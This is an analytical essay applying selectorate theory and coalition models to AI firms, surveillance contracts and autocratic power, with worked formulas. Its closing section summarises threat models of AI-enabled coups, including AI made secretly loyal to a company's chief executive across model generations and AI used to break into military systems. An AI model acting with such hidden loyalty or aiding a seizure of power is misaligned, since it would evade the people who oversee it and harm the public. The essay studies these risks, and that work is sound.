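The firm's contribution to revenue is harder to fit into the theory, which treats the pool of resources, R, as independent of any one supporter. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an extreme scenario in which a few AI companies absorb much of the global economy, including energy and logistics. They could then deny access to critical applications, which Carvalho compares to a national strike against a country. In this scenario, a ruler who lost the firm's backing would also lose much of R. A challenger who won the firm would gain those resources, so the ruler and the challenger would both bid more for it than for an ordinary supporter.

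### Can AI solve the ruler's information problem?

A ruler needs to know what her subjects want, which officials are failing and who is plotting against her. Egorov and Sonin argue that autocrats are bad at finding this out because each way of doing so harms them politically.

A free press would inform the ruler, but it would also tell citizens about her mistakes and how many other people oppose her. She can rely on secret services instead, but then she must share power and rents with them. Karpa and colleagues similarly argue that heavy censorship can leave a central government dependent on regional bureaucrats or the security services, who use that dependence to advance their own agendas.

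A competent adviser is more likely to notice a real threat, but he is also more likely to join the ruler's enemies when she is weak. An insecure ruler therefore prefers loyal but incompetent advisers, and that choice leaves her poorly informed. Egorov and Sonin suggest that this ignorance helps to explain Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands, Saddam Hussein's annexation of Kuwait and Nicolae Ceaușescu's decision to call a mass meeting in December 1989. Each began a chain of events that ended the regime. Egorov and Sonin also cite evidence that Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people.

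AI surveillance avoids some of these problems. A ruler can use it to gather information without informing the public, and to check what a governor says about his province against payments, movements and messages. A ruler would also have less need to trust a clever minister if software could do the analysis.

But the software depends on its data. People who know the state is watching will hide their opinions, and officials can falsify records. Facial recognition can identify the people at a demonstration, but it cannot show whether a general who salutes the ruler would obey an order to disperse them. AI is therefore likely to help more with monitoring the public than with judging the loyalty of insiders, who pose the main threat in selectorate theory.

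The ruler also has to trust whoever maintains the system. If a single company trains the model, updates it and decides what to flag, it is in the position that Egorov and Sonin describe for secret services. The ruler could again have to choose between loyalty and competence, this time among companies. The most capable firm may have foreign customers and good relations with possible successors, while a firm she fully controls may have a worse product. She could reduce this dependence by buying from several firms and comparing their reports, or by running the system herself if she had enough skilled staff. These are inferences, since Egorov and Sonin discuss digital surveillance only as an alternative to a free press and do not consider who supplies it.

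### What the ruler can pay

Most of the rewards an AI firm might want mix private and public benefits, as the defence contract in the first section does. The table applies the theory's definitions to the most likely rewards.

| Payment | Private benefit to the firm | Possible public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contract | Profit beyond what open bidding would allow | Better services, if the system works and citizens use it |
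| Protection from competitors | Monopoly profit | Usually none |
| Land, power and chips | Cheaper or earlier supply than rivals get | New power lines or generators that others can use |
| Government data | Training material that rivals lack | New commercial products |
| Legal immunity | Freedom from lawsuits and prosecution | Usually none, and injured people lose their remedy |

Carvalho's scenario combines several of these. Governments that are under pressure from foreign rivals and need economic growth create a separate legal and regulatory sphere for AI companies. This gives the companies an advantage in buying other businesses. The governments act partly for the public's benefit, but the privileges go to a few firms.

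Data and immunity are unusual rewards because they cost the ruler little money. Once the state has collected surveillance data, she can give a firm a copy and keep the original. Karpa and colleagues describe this as an input subsidy, which autocracies can offer more easily because they have weaker limits on data sharing. Immunity costs her no money, at least until people harmed by the firm make trouble for her.

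The pay formula from the first section suggests that cheap payments of this kind favour the sitting ruler. Take the ruler with $1,000, 10 supporters, a selectorate of 1,000 and δ = 0.9. She had to pay each supporter about $10.09 a round because the challenger was offering $100 at once. Now suppose that one supporter is a firm, and that immunity is worth $10 a round to it and costs either leader nothing. The challenger can offer immunity too, but he cannot make it worth more than $10 in his first round. If x is the cash that the ruler adds, the firm will stay when

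(10 + x) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 100 + 9 × 0.01 × (10 + x).

The left side is the value of receiving immunity and x dollars in every round. The right side is the value of immunity and $100 now, plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of the ruler's package in each later round. Solving for x gives about $1.10, so immunity replaces about nine-tenths of the cash. If the firm is certain to keep its place under the challenger, the loyalty discount and the saving from immunity both disappear, and the ruler has to pay the full $100 as well as grant immunity.

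The calculation assumes that the firm believes the ruler's promise. Egorov and Sonin argue that autocrats have particular difficulty making credible promises because little constrains them later. A ruler who grants a monopoly this year can revoke it next year or seize the firm. Carvalho notes that governments nationalised factories or put them under state control during major wars. Beraja and colleagues suggest that an autocrat's continuing need for AI could make her promises to protect its developers more believable, though they do not test this.

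### Evidence from China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial-recognition AI helps local governments in China control unrest, and whether the resulting contracts help the AI firms.

They took reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news coverage. They identified 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms among almost three million government procurement contracts dated 2013 to 2019. They then added the firms' software registrations and export deals.

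When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, its public security purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The increase came mostly after the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. But something else, such as an economic shock, could have caused both, so the researchers used local weather to isolate differences in unrest unrelated to purchasing plans. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, much closer to the original 0.20.

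Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of public security AI reduced the effect of that weather by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought. The result for AI alone is less certain, since in two of the four versions of the test it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

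The researchers found that companies whose first government contract was for public security in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter produced about 10 more software products within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were commercial and between three and four were for government. The companies had not been growing faster than others before they won the contracts.

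Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the researchers also compared these companies with those that won non-security contracts in places with as much unrest. The security contracts led to about 10 extra products in the basic comparison. After the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant when they used weather to predict unrest. Security contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which is a large effect because few of these firms export. The researchers found no evidence that other facial-recognition firms suffered.

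These results cover one technology in one country, before large language models were in wide use. Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive for a contract from its timing. Their main analysis leaves out contracts with central and provincial governments, and provincial contracts are almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily watched regions. They count new products, most of which are small improvements, and cannot tell whether the growth in facial recognition drew resources from other kinds of AI. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

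The study supports the idea that a ruler and her suppliers can both gain from a trade in surveillance. The firms received data and revenue, and their gains reached the commercial market, so what began as a private good had some wider benefit. However, protesters are mostly outside the winning coalition. The study therefore shows that AI can help a ruler against revolt from below, but it provides little evidence about its use against a general or party leader who is thinking of backing a challenger.

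In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same team (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that China exports much more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, particularly from China and after domestic unrest. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The purchases coincide with a wider decline in the importing countries' institutions, but the timing alone cannot show that the technology caused the decline.

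Foreign suppliers raise a problem for the theory's definitions. A Chinese company that runs another country's police cameras has no institutional say in who governs there, so it cannot belong to the selectorate or the winning coalition. It could still influence whether the ruler survives, and the Chinese government could pressure it to do so.

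## When would a ruler be unable to do without the firm?

Every ruler relies on companies that she could replace. In selectorate theory, a company's bargaining power depends more on whether the next ruler would also need it than on how useful it is to the current one.

### The firm's own odds

The pay formula in the first section uses W/S as every supporter's inclusion probability. Each supporter weighs only his own prospects, so the formula works just as well with the firm's own probability, q:

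required pay = challenger's offer × (1 − δ) / (1 − δq).

The formula still covers only private goods and ignores affinity. The results below are inferences from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

| Firm's inclusion probability (q) | Required pay, δ = 0.9 | Required pay, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1% of the challenger's offer | 50.3% |
| 0.50 | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.90 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
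| 0.99 | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At δ = 0.9, the firm's price rises slowly and then very fast as its chance of keeping its place under the next ruler increases. A firm with an even chance costs less than twice as much as one that the next ruler would almost certainly drop. A firm with nine chances in ten settles for about half of the challenger's offer. A ruler can therefore save a lot by leaving the firm in some real doubt about its place under a successor, even if it would probably keep that place.

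A firm that every ruler would need has a q of 1, so it has no reason to be loyal and the ruler must match the challenger's full offer. In the earlier example, the ruler has $1,000, ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000. If one of the ten is such a firm, she pays it $100 and the other nine about $10.09 each, or about $191 in all. She keeps $809, compared with $899 when all ten were easy to replace.

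Few firms are irreplaceable for ever. A new ruler is more likely to need the firm for a while, until he has moved the state's systems to another supplier. Suppose that he must keep it for T rounds after taking office, and that it then has only the ordinary chance q of staying. The same comparison between staying and defecting gives

required pay = challenger's offer × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δᵀ⁺¹(1 − q)).

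With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the ruler must pay the firm 12 percent of the challenger's offer if T is 2, 16 percent if T is 5, 24 percent if T is 10 and 48 percent if T is 20. If a round lasts a year, a firm that takes two years to replace can charge barely more than one that the next ruler could replace immediately, and the ruler has to pay much more only if replacing the firm would take a decade or two.

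The challenger's offer is $100 in these figures because the model makes leaders pay all coalition members equally. Without that rule, he could offer far more to a firm that he cannot win without, such as one that controls the system carrying orders to the army. He could fill the other nine places with people from outside the ruler's coalition, who get nothing now and would join him for very little, and promise the firm nearly the whole $1,000. If the firm were also sure of keeping its place in his coalition afterwards, the ruler would have to match that offer in every round. She could stop paying her other nine supporters, since no challenger could win with them alone, but the firm would still take almost everything.

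If the next ruler could replace the same firm after two years, she would have to pay it only about $122 a round. A firm is dangerous when it can decide a contest for power and the winner would still need it many years later.

### When the present ruler is unreliable too

The formula overstates the sitting ruler's advantage because it assumes that supporters are certain of their places as long as she survives. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, lists rulers for whom this assumption is plainly wrong, including Stalin, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein. Rivals inside the coalition can be as dangerous to a supporter as the ruler is. In Ethiopia in the 1970s, factions on the ruling council, the Derg, jailed or executed one another until nearly all of its chief founders were gone.

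Zeilberger compares two extremes. In one, supporters are sure of the ruler and unsure of the challenger, as in the original model. In the other, they are equally unsure of both, so the ruler loses her advantage and must match everything the challenger can offer.

Her worked example has 10,000 citizens, all of them in the selectorate, and a coalition of 300. When only the challenger is uncertain, the ruler provides 352 units of public goods and 43 units of private goods per supporter, and keeps 20,780 units of money, about a fifth of her revenue. When both are uncertain, she provides 602 units of public goods and 52 of private goods per supporter, and keeps nothing. (The paper gives δ as 0.55 and the parameter for tax income as 0.5, but the results fit only if the two values change places.)

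The two cases fit into one expression if p is the firm's chance of keeping its place in any later round under the present ruler:

required pay = challenger's offer × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ(p − q)).

When p is 1, this reduces to the formula above. When p equals q, the ruler pays the challenger's full offer. Only the gap between the two chances matters, so a firm that puts its chances at 60 percent under her and 10 percent under her rival costs the same 18 percent as one that puts them at 100 percent and 50 percent. If the firm rates its chances higher under the challenger, the ruler pays more than his full offer.

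A ruler who often turns on her suppliers must therefore give more to those she keeps. Zeilberger infers that members of a coalition may even welcome a purge that they expect to survive. If this applies to AI firms, jailing one founder could force the ruler to give the others more to keep their support, unless they expect a new ruler to treat them at least as badly. The effect fades as the coalition grows, so it matters mostly in autocracies. Zeilberger admits that her model predicts more public goods as well as more private ones under uncertainty, which does not fit Stalin's and Amin's regimes.

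### Supporters of unequal power

Inclusion probability describes what a firm can expect, but not how strong it is. The original model cannot describe a firm's strength either, because it treats all supporters as equally strong. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) drops this assumption.

In the model, each person has some amount of power, comparable to guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. There is no separate ruler. A group with more than half of the total power can take control, and it then expels everyone else for good. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners may split again, and the stronger part may expel the weaker. Everyone wants to end up in the final ruling group with as large a share of its power as possible, so everyone prefers weak partners.

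A group survives only if it is self-enforcing. This means that it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, so it has to be worked out from the smallest groups upwards:

- One person alone is always self-enforcing.
- Two people of unequal power never are, because the stronger expels the weaker.
- Three people with powers 3, 4 and 5 are. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be next, so he refuses. The person with 5 cannot win alone against 7.

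The paper's first theorem shows that, in any set of people, the group that rules is the one with the least total power among those that can win and are self-enforcing. If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a game in which members take turns proposing coalitions and voting on them has the same result.

Suppose that 3, 4 and 5 already rule together and a fourth member arrives, such as an AI firm. The theorem gives these results:

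| Firm's power | Power needed to win | Who rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 7 | The firm, 3 and 4 | Their total of 9 is the lowest of any self-enforcing winning group, so the member with 5 loses his place |
| 10 | more than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 | Their total is 12, and in any trio with the firm, the firm could expel the other two |
| 13 | more than 12.5 | The firm alone | The other three have only 12 between them |

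Giving the firm 2 creates a tie, since 2 and 3 add up to 5, and the paper's guarantee that its game has a single outcome applies only when there are no ties. Giving the firm 2.5 instead avoids ties and leads to the same result.

If the firm's power is below 1, it is too weak to be a useful partner, and the three incumbents rule without it. Between 1 and 5, it replaces the strongest incumbent in the coalition. Between 5 and 12, the incumbents exclude it, so the firm can lose its place by growing stronger. Above 12, it rules alone.

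Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example with five members, in which the strongest belongs to the ruling group when her power is 21 but not when it is 40. They also prove that, under simple majority, a self-enforcing group is no longer self-enforcing if it gains or loses any single member. A ruling group in this model therefore cannot add an AI firm, change nothing else, and remain self-enforcing.

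The model's example is the Soviet Politburo, the party's highest body, simplified to five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. That group is self-enforcing. If the member with 20 dies, the three weakest combine to remove the one with 10. Stalin died in March 1953, and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, became the most powerful politician in the country. Four months later his colleagues had him arrested, and he was tried and executed. The numbers were chosen to fit the story, so the example illustrates the model but does not test it.

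The model assumes that power stays fixed, but an AI firm's power probably would not. Suppose the firm joins the coalition with a power of 2 and then grows while its two partners stay at 3 and 4. Until the firm reaches 7, the partners could expel it together, but the member with 3 refuses because the member with 4 would expel him next. Once the firm passes 7, it can expel them both. This is an inference, since the paper leaves changing power to later research, and a partner who foresaw the firm's growth might act differently. Still, the example suggests that a ruling group has a better chance of keeping a growing firm out than of removing it later.

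In the model, it is also hard for a supporter to be indispensable without being able to rule alone. Under simple majority, the others cannot win without the firm only if it has at least half of all the power, and with more than half it needs nobody else. Except at exactly half, the firm can be indispensable but unable to rule alone only when a group needs more than a simple majority. If a group needs more than two-thirds of the power, for example, a firm with between one-third and two-thirds can block everyone else but cannot rule alone. Many states may work like this, because holding power takes an army, revenue and officials who obey, and a group with only one of these cannot govern. A higher threshold does not always protect strong members. If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and the threshold is 58 percent, the 3 and the 4 can drop the 5 and safely rule as a pair, because the 4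 is not strong enough to expel the 3, as it would be under simple majority.

The assumption that fits an AI firm least well is that coalition members' power adds up. A general's soldiers and a landowner's money are separate resources, but a firm that runs the general's communications could reduce his power as well as use its own, so a fixed number can't represent the firm's power.

### Why rulers avoid the most capable agents

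The weighted model gives incumbents a reason to avoid strong partners, much as Egorov and Sonin's insecure ruler avoids competent advisers because they may join her enemies. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model that he wrote with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the vizier, or chief minister, may take power himself.

The ruler decides whether to recruit an agent whose competence she can see. A competent agent brings her more money and control, but he is also more likely to win a contest for power, so she has to share more with him to keep him content. There are three typical outcomes, each named after a historical figure:

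- A ruler who is too incompetent to trust herself in a contest recruits nobody, as Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister.
- Most rulers who do recruit choose someone in the middle, as Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but no Trotsky.
- A very competent ruler can afford a very competent agent, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey.

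In their abstract for the American Economic Association conference session *Models of Autocracy* (2026), the three authors add that competent agents have more reason to attempt a coup, because they would be better at preventing coups once in power. Gehlbach notes that rulers are also more likely to rule alone when holding office is very profitable, since an agent then has more to gain by seizing it.

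If AI made the state much richer, this model would predict that the ruler would be more suspicious of the people who run the AI. But the owner of an AI firm may not want to govern. In that case the older model fits him better, and the danger to the ruler is that he backs someone else.

Bringing the firm into the coalition can increase the danger to the ruler. In the same session, the political scientist Jack Paine presented a model of what he calls the threat-enhancing effect. Sharing power makes a ruler's promises believable but also gives the other side the means to attack her, so she may prefer to risk a revolt. A contract that gives a firm access to military networks could have this effect, because the access that assures the firm of its place would also help it remove her.

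Rulers in these models settle for a mediocre agent because his shortcomings cost them only some income. Choosing a mediocre AI firm could do more harm if a foreign rival is using the best one. A ruler who fears invasion more than a coup would probably accept the risk of relying on the stronger firm. The models leave out foreign threats, so this too is an inference.

### How replaceable are AI firms today?

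An AI firm's inclusion probability depends mainly on whether rivals make something comparable and how long the state would take to switch to it. It also depends on who controls the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it runs on, and on whether a new ruler could seize the company and keep it working.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted barely three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

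The record-holders in Epoch AI's list are models rather than companies, so a company can keep the lead when one of its models loses it. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, came directly after OpenAI's o3. Even so, no company has held a long, clear lead since GPT-4's first year. A ruler who wanted a model about as good as the best could have found another supplier within months.

The American government has several leading AI firms within its reach. Other rulers have to import the best models, use weaker domestic ones, or run models that anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every leading model since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

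Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what any firm can demand from a ruler, because the ruler can run a copy without the developer's permission. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from about three months in October 2025. The four-month gap equals eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some skills that matter to a state, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026.

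The average may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that private testers may run open models through outside providers that serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

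How much the gap matters depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue. In an Epoch AI study from October 2026, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A tax office or police force could probably manage with a model from last spring, but an army might need a newer one during a cyberattack.

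If a round lasts a year, a lag of four to seven months is less than one round, so in the formula with T it adds almost nothing to what the ruler must pay. On these figures, a lead in capability alone does not make a firm indispensable.

Computing power may matter more, because a state that has downloaded a model still needs chips and data centres to run it for millions of users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. When capacity is scarce, a new ruler may find plenty of models but nobody with spare computers to run them. Open models would then make developers easier to replace and data centre owners harder to replace.

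The capability index does not measure how hard it is to leave a supplier. A ministry that has used one firm's AI for years has software written around it, staff who are used to it, and records in formats that suit it. An army would have to test a new system before trusting it with orders. The time this switching and testing takes, rather than the quality of rival models, would determine T, and it could easily be longer than the gap between open and closed models. It also grows with use, so a firm that is easy to replace at its first contract may be hard to replace ten years later.

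A ruler's ability to seize the company has a different effect, because it separates the technology from its owners. A new ruler might be unable to govern without the firm's systems and still dismiss its founder, take over its data centres and put an official in charge. The new ruler would then be certain to keep the systems but not the founder. The founder chooses between the ruler and the challenger, so the formula should use his own chance of being kept. This holds only if the systems would keep running without him. If the weights are abroad, or if the engineers would leave with the founder, the new ruler has to keep him too.

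### What the ruler can do about it

A ruler who expects this has several defences. The table shows how each would affect the firm's chance of a place under the next ruler and its weight in a contest for power. These effects are inferences from the models above.

| Defence | Firm's chance under the next ruler (q) | Firm's weight in a contest | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Falls if each can do the others' work | Falls | Each supplier may control a different essential service |
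| An in-house model | Falls | Passes to the officials who run the model | Those officials |
| State ownership | Falls for the founder | Passes to managers the ruler appoints | Skilled staff may leave |
| Threat of seizure | Falls only if the challenger would seize the firm too | Unchanged until she acts | The firm may act first |

Using several suppliers is the most natural defence where there are many competent firms, as in Chinese facial recognition. It works best when the firms' work overlaps. If one firm runs army logistics, another runs tax and a third runs the police cameras, the ruler cannot replace any of them, and each can demand more. A second firm that already runs part of the same service can take over in days, so the first firm can no longer decide a contest by switching sides. The second supplier does not have to be quite as good, because even a one-in-ten chance of being dropped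 nearly halves what the first firm can demand.

Breaking up a strong firm can push an incumbent out of the ruling coalition. In the weighted example, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 shut out a firm with a power of 10. If they split it into firms with powers of 4.4 and 5.6, the lightest self-enforcing group that can win is the members with 3 and 4 plus the smaller firm, with a total of 11.4 out of 22. The incumbent with 5 loses his place, so he would do better to leave the firm whole and excluded, even though breaking it up looks safer.

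An in-house model gives the ruler an alternative to the firm. If she has the computers and the staff, she can download an open-weight model instead of training her own, and accept a lag of some months. But the head of the agency that runs it is a vizier in the full sense. If the ruler follows the pattern in Gehlbach's model, she will choose someone of middling ability, which makes the in-house system worse. She may still prefer him to a company, because she can dismiss an official more easily than she can replace a firm with its own data centres, investors and foreign customers.

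State ownership lets the ruler replace the founder with a manager she chooses. The manager knows that the next ruler can dismiss him just as easily, so his q is low and he needs little reward to stay loyal. But ownership also makes office more valuable, because whoever takes power also gets the firm. In Gehlbach's model a more valuable office makes the ruler warier of any agent, and a challenger who expects to inherit the firm can offer his supporters more. If the best engineers leave because they dislike working for the state, the firm may no longer be worth much.

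Threatening to seize the firm is the least expensive defence for a ruler, but it can easily backfire. In the formula with p and q, a threat that comes only from the sitting ruler lowers p, which narrows the gap between p and q and raises the firm's price. The threat helps her only if the firm expects the challenger to be worse. A ruler is in the best position if she has a record of leaving firms alone and her likely successors have promised to nationalise them. If the ruler and the challenger would both seize the firm, the threat gives it no reason to prefer either, and it sells to the higher bidder.

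A ruler also has more power over the firm if she threatens it early, while it is a small supplier that can do little except comply or leave the country. Once it carries the army's orders, it could change sides before her officials reached its data centres.

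## What changes when the firm's AI replaces other supporters?

An AI firm's systems might do the work of officers, censors or tax inspectors whose loyalty a ruler used to buy. She would then need fewer people to stay in power, even if she did not have to buy the firm's loyalty. In selectorate theory, this is a bigger change than adding one expensive supporter, because the number of people a ruler needs largely determines whether she spends money on the public. Nobody appears to have published a model of this case, so the calculations below are inferences from the theory's simplest version.

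### From 60 supporters to 20

If the ruler with $1,000 needs 60 supporters, she can give each of them only $16.67 in private rewards. A public good worth $20 to everyone is better for them, so she provides that instead. She has to spend the whole $1,000 on it, like any ruler who rewards supporters only with public goods.

Suppose AI does the work of 40 of the 60 supporters. The other 20 could each have $50 in private rewards, which they would prefer to the $20 each gets from the public good, so the public good disappears. This happens once fewer than 50 supporters remain, so the first ten replacements don't affect the public, but the eleventh leaves everyone outside the coalition $20 worse off.

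Suppose also that one firm makes the AI and only this ruler can ever hire it. A challenger would still need 60 people and would still have to provide the public good, so each of the ruler's 20 supporters could get $20 in every round by defecting. The ruler must therefore pay them $20 each, or $400 in all, which leaves her $600. The firm could charge her almost all of that $600, because without the AI she would keep nothing.

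### Who else can hire the AI?

The table keeps the selectorate of 1,000 people and the value of δ = 0.9 from the earlier examples.

| Who can hire the AI | What a defector expects | Pay for each of the 20 | Left for the ruler and the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the present ruler | The $20 public good in every round | $20 | $600 |
| Whoever holds office | The public good once, then a 2% chance of a place | $2.04 | $959 |
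| The ruler and the challenger | $50 once, then a 2% chance of a place | $5.09 | $898 |

Supporters do worst when the firm stays out of the contest and works for whoever wins. A challenger without AI needs 60 people to take power, but once in office he can hire the firm and keep only 20. His recruits can foresee this, so they expect $20 once and almost nothing afterwards.

If several equally good firms sell to both sides, competition pushes their fees down towards the cost of running the systems. The ruler then keeps most of the $898, and the firms are only suppliers.

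A single firm that can sell to either side helps choose the ruler, because a leader with its AI needs only 20 supporters instead of 60. The firm is therefore a member of the winning coalition. It is still weaker than the indispensable firm of the previous section, because a leader who refuses its price can go back to relying on 60 people and providing the public good. To draw 20 recruits away from such a leader, the firm's client would have to give each of them at least $20, so he could pay the firm no more than $600 that round.

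This limit lasts only while the 40 people are available. Once the officers have retired and nobody has trained their successors, the ruler has no one to replace the AI, and the firm can ask for far more.

### Imperfect AI and a changing budget

These sums assume that AI does everything the 40 people did without creating any new essential supporters. If ten technicians can switch the systems off, the ruler needs their support too, which brings her coalition to 30 people. If only she can hire the firm, the most it can charge then falls from $600 to $400, or by $20 for each essential technician. With 30 of them, the coalition is back to 50 people and the AI is worth nothing to her.

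The calculations also assume a constant budget of $1,000. If the public good was schools or roads, losing it would probably make citizens less productive and reduce the ruler's revenue. But the budget could fall to just over $400 before each of the 20 got less value from an equal share of it than from the old public good.

A larger budget would not bring the public good back in this simple version. Whether the ruler is rich or poor, a dollar spent on the public good is worth two cents to each person, while a dollar divided among 20 supporters gives each of them five cents. AI could bring the public good back by making it cheaper. If the same $1,000 bought a public good worth more than $50 to each person, even 20 supporters would prefer it to private rewards. Tutoring or medical advice might become this cheap, because an AI system costs little to copy. This is the best reason to think a small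 coalition with AI might still serve the public.

### Needing people to rule and needing people to work

A ruler needs some people to keep her in power and many more to produce the wealth she spends. AI could reduce both needs, but most warnings about it focus on one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that loyal AI could free a dictator from his supporters, which concerns the first need. They add that such a leader could keep the same values in force for much longer. Human supporters may change their minds, but a regime could store one loyal copy of an AI model and keep using it to replace its AI workforce.

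The stored copy would become outdated, however, as foreign rivals improved their systems. A ruler who feared invasion would have to update hers, and each update would give the developers a new chance to change whose orders the system follows. She could avoid this risk only if she had no serious rivals or could do the updating herself.

Carvalho describes a tail risk in which AI and robots replace workers. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and industrialists needed healthy, educated workers who did not strike, so he thinks elites had selfish reasons to accept public schools, health care and a welfare state. If AI and robots did the work, these reasons would disappear, and so would any reason to pay the unemployed a basic income. A rich family could convert its car factory to make household robots. If those robots grew the family's food and made its clothes, the state would have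 no sales or wages to tax.

Cheap AI would not solve this problem, because an owner who can replace his workers cheaply needs them even less. Carvalho says this part of his scenario does not depend on how concentrated the AI industry is, though he thinks low-cost models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, make the leading firms more likely to lose their market power.

A better objection is that AI may not replace most workers. Earlier waves of automation moved people into new tasks, and Carvalho quotes a 2023 book in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without ending work. AI has improved a great deal since, so their forecast is weak evidence. But even if many workers lose their jobs, those who run ports or power stations may remain hard to replace. If so, they can still strike, and the ruler still has a reason to please them.

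Scholars also disagree about why elites began to share power. Carvalho emphasises the fear of socialist revolution. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research and doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause. He finds three other reasons:

- Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution.
- Governments needed mass armies and higher taxes to fight wars, and offered the vote in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars.
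- Employers came to depend on educated workers.

If armies were the main reason for the public's influence, automated weapons would reduce that influence more than automated offices would. We cannot tell from a literature review which reason mattered most, but AI could weaken all three. Von Knebel concludes that the greatest dangers to democracy are the automation of labour and rising inequality, and that automated armies and cheaper repression contribute.

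### Is AI income like oil income?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare AI with oil in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Governments that rely on oil revenue need taxpayers less and tend to answer to them less, a pattern known as the resource curse. If a government could raise huge sums by taxing AI companies, its leaders might also lose their economic reason to keep citizens prosperous. Other writers call this the intelligence curse.

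Selectorate theory distinguishes tax revenue from free resources, and income from AI would be closer to free resources. A ruler who relied on it could restrict education and free movement to prevent a revolt and lose much less money than a ruler who depends on taxes.

But AI income may be harder to collect than oil income. An oil field cannot leave the country, but Carvalho points out that an AI company can put a regional headquarters in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using its intellectual property, so governments outside the United States may collect little. An oil exporter also sells to foreigners, while an AI company that sells mostly at home needs domestic customers with money. A ruler who let her citizens become poor would therefore lose some of the income that was supposed to make her less dependent on them. This objection is weakest for a country whose AI companies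 sell to the whole world.

Von Knebel describes research that instead explains the politics of oil states by whether wealth can move abroad. When it can, governments cannot tax it heavily, so the rich have less to fear from giving the poor a vote. Oil wealth cannot move, so its owners resist democracy. AI wealth is a mixture, since data centres stay where they are but the models that run in them can be copied abroad. On this account, AI's effect on democracy would depend on whether data centres or models earned most of the profit.

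### Whose orders does the AI follow?

So far the AI has worked for whoever paid for it. Forethought examines what could happen if it did not, and when a few people might use it to seize power. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks, which they stress was far beyond the systems of 2025. They identify three dangers.

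One possibility is AI that openly puts one leader's orders above everything else, which has been called singular loyalty. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, which has always limited rulers. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and could use that position to press for AI that obeys her. It is also hard to write rules for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal, and a war could rush the decision.

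The second danger is AI that seems to serve the state but secretly obeys someone else, most likely the head of the company that made it. For example, a chief executive could replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the one after it, and eventually the company's AI would design the army's robots.

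The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could break into the army's automated systems, or design and build weapons of their own without employing anyone who might warn the government.

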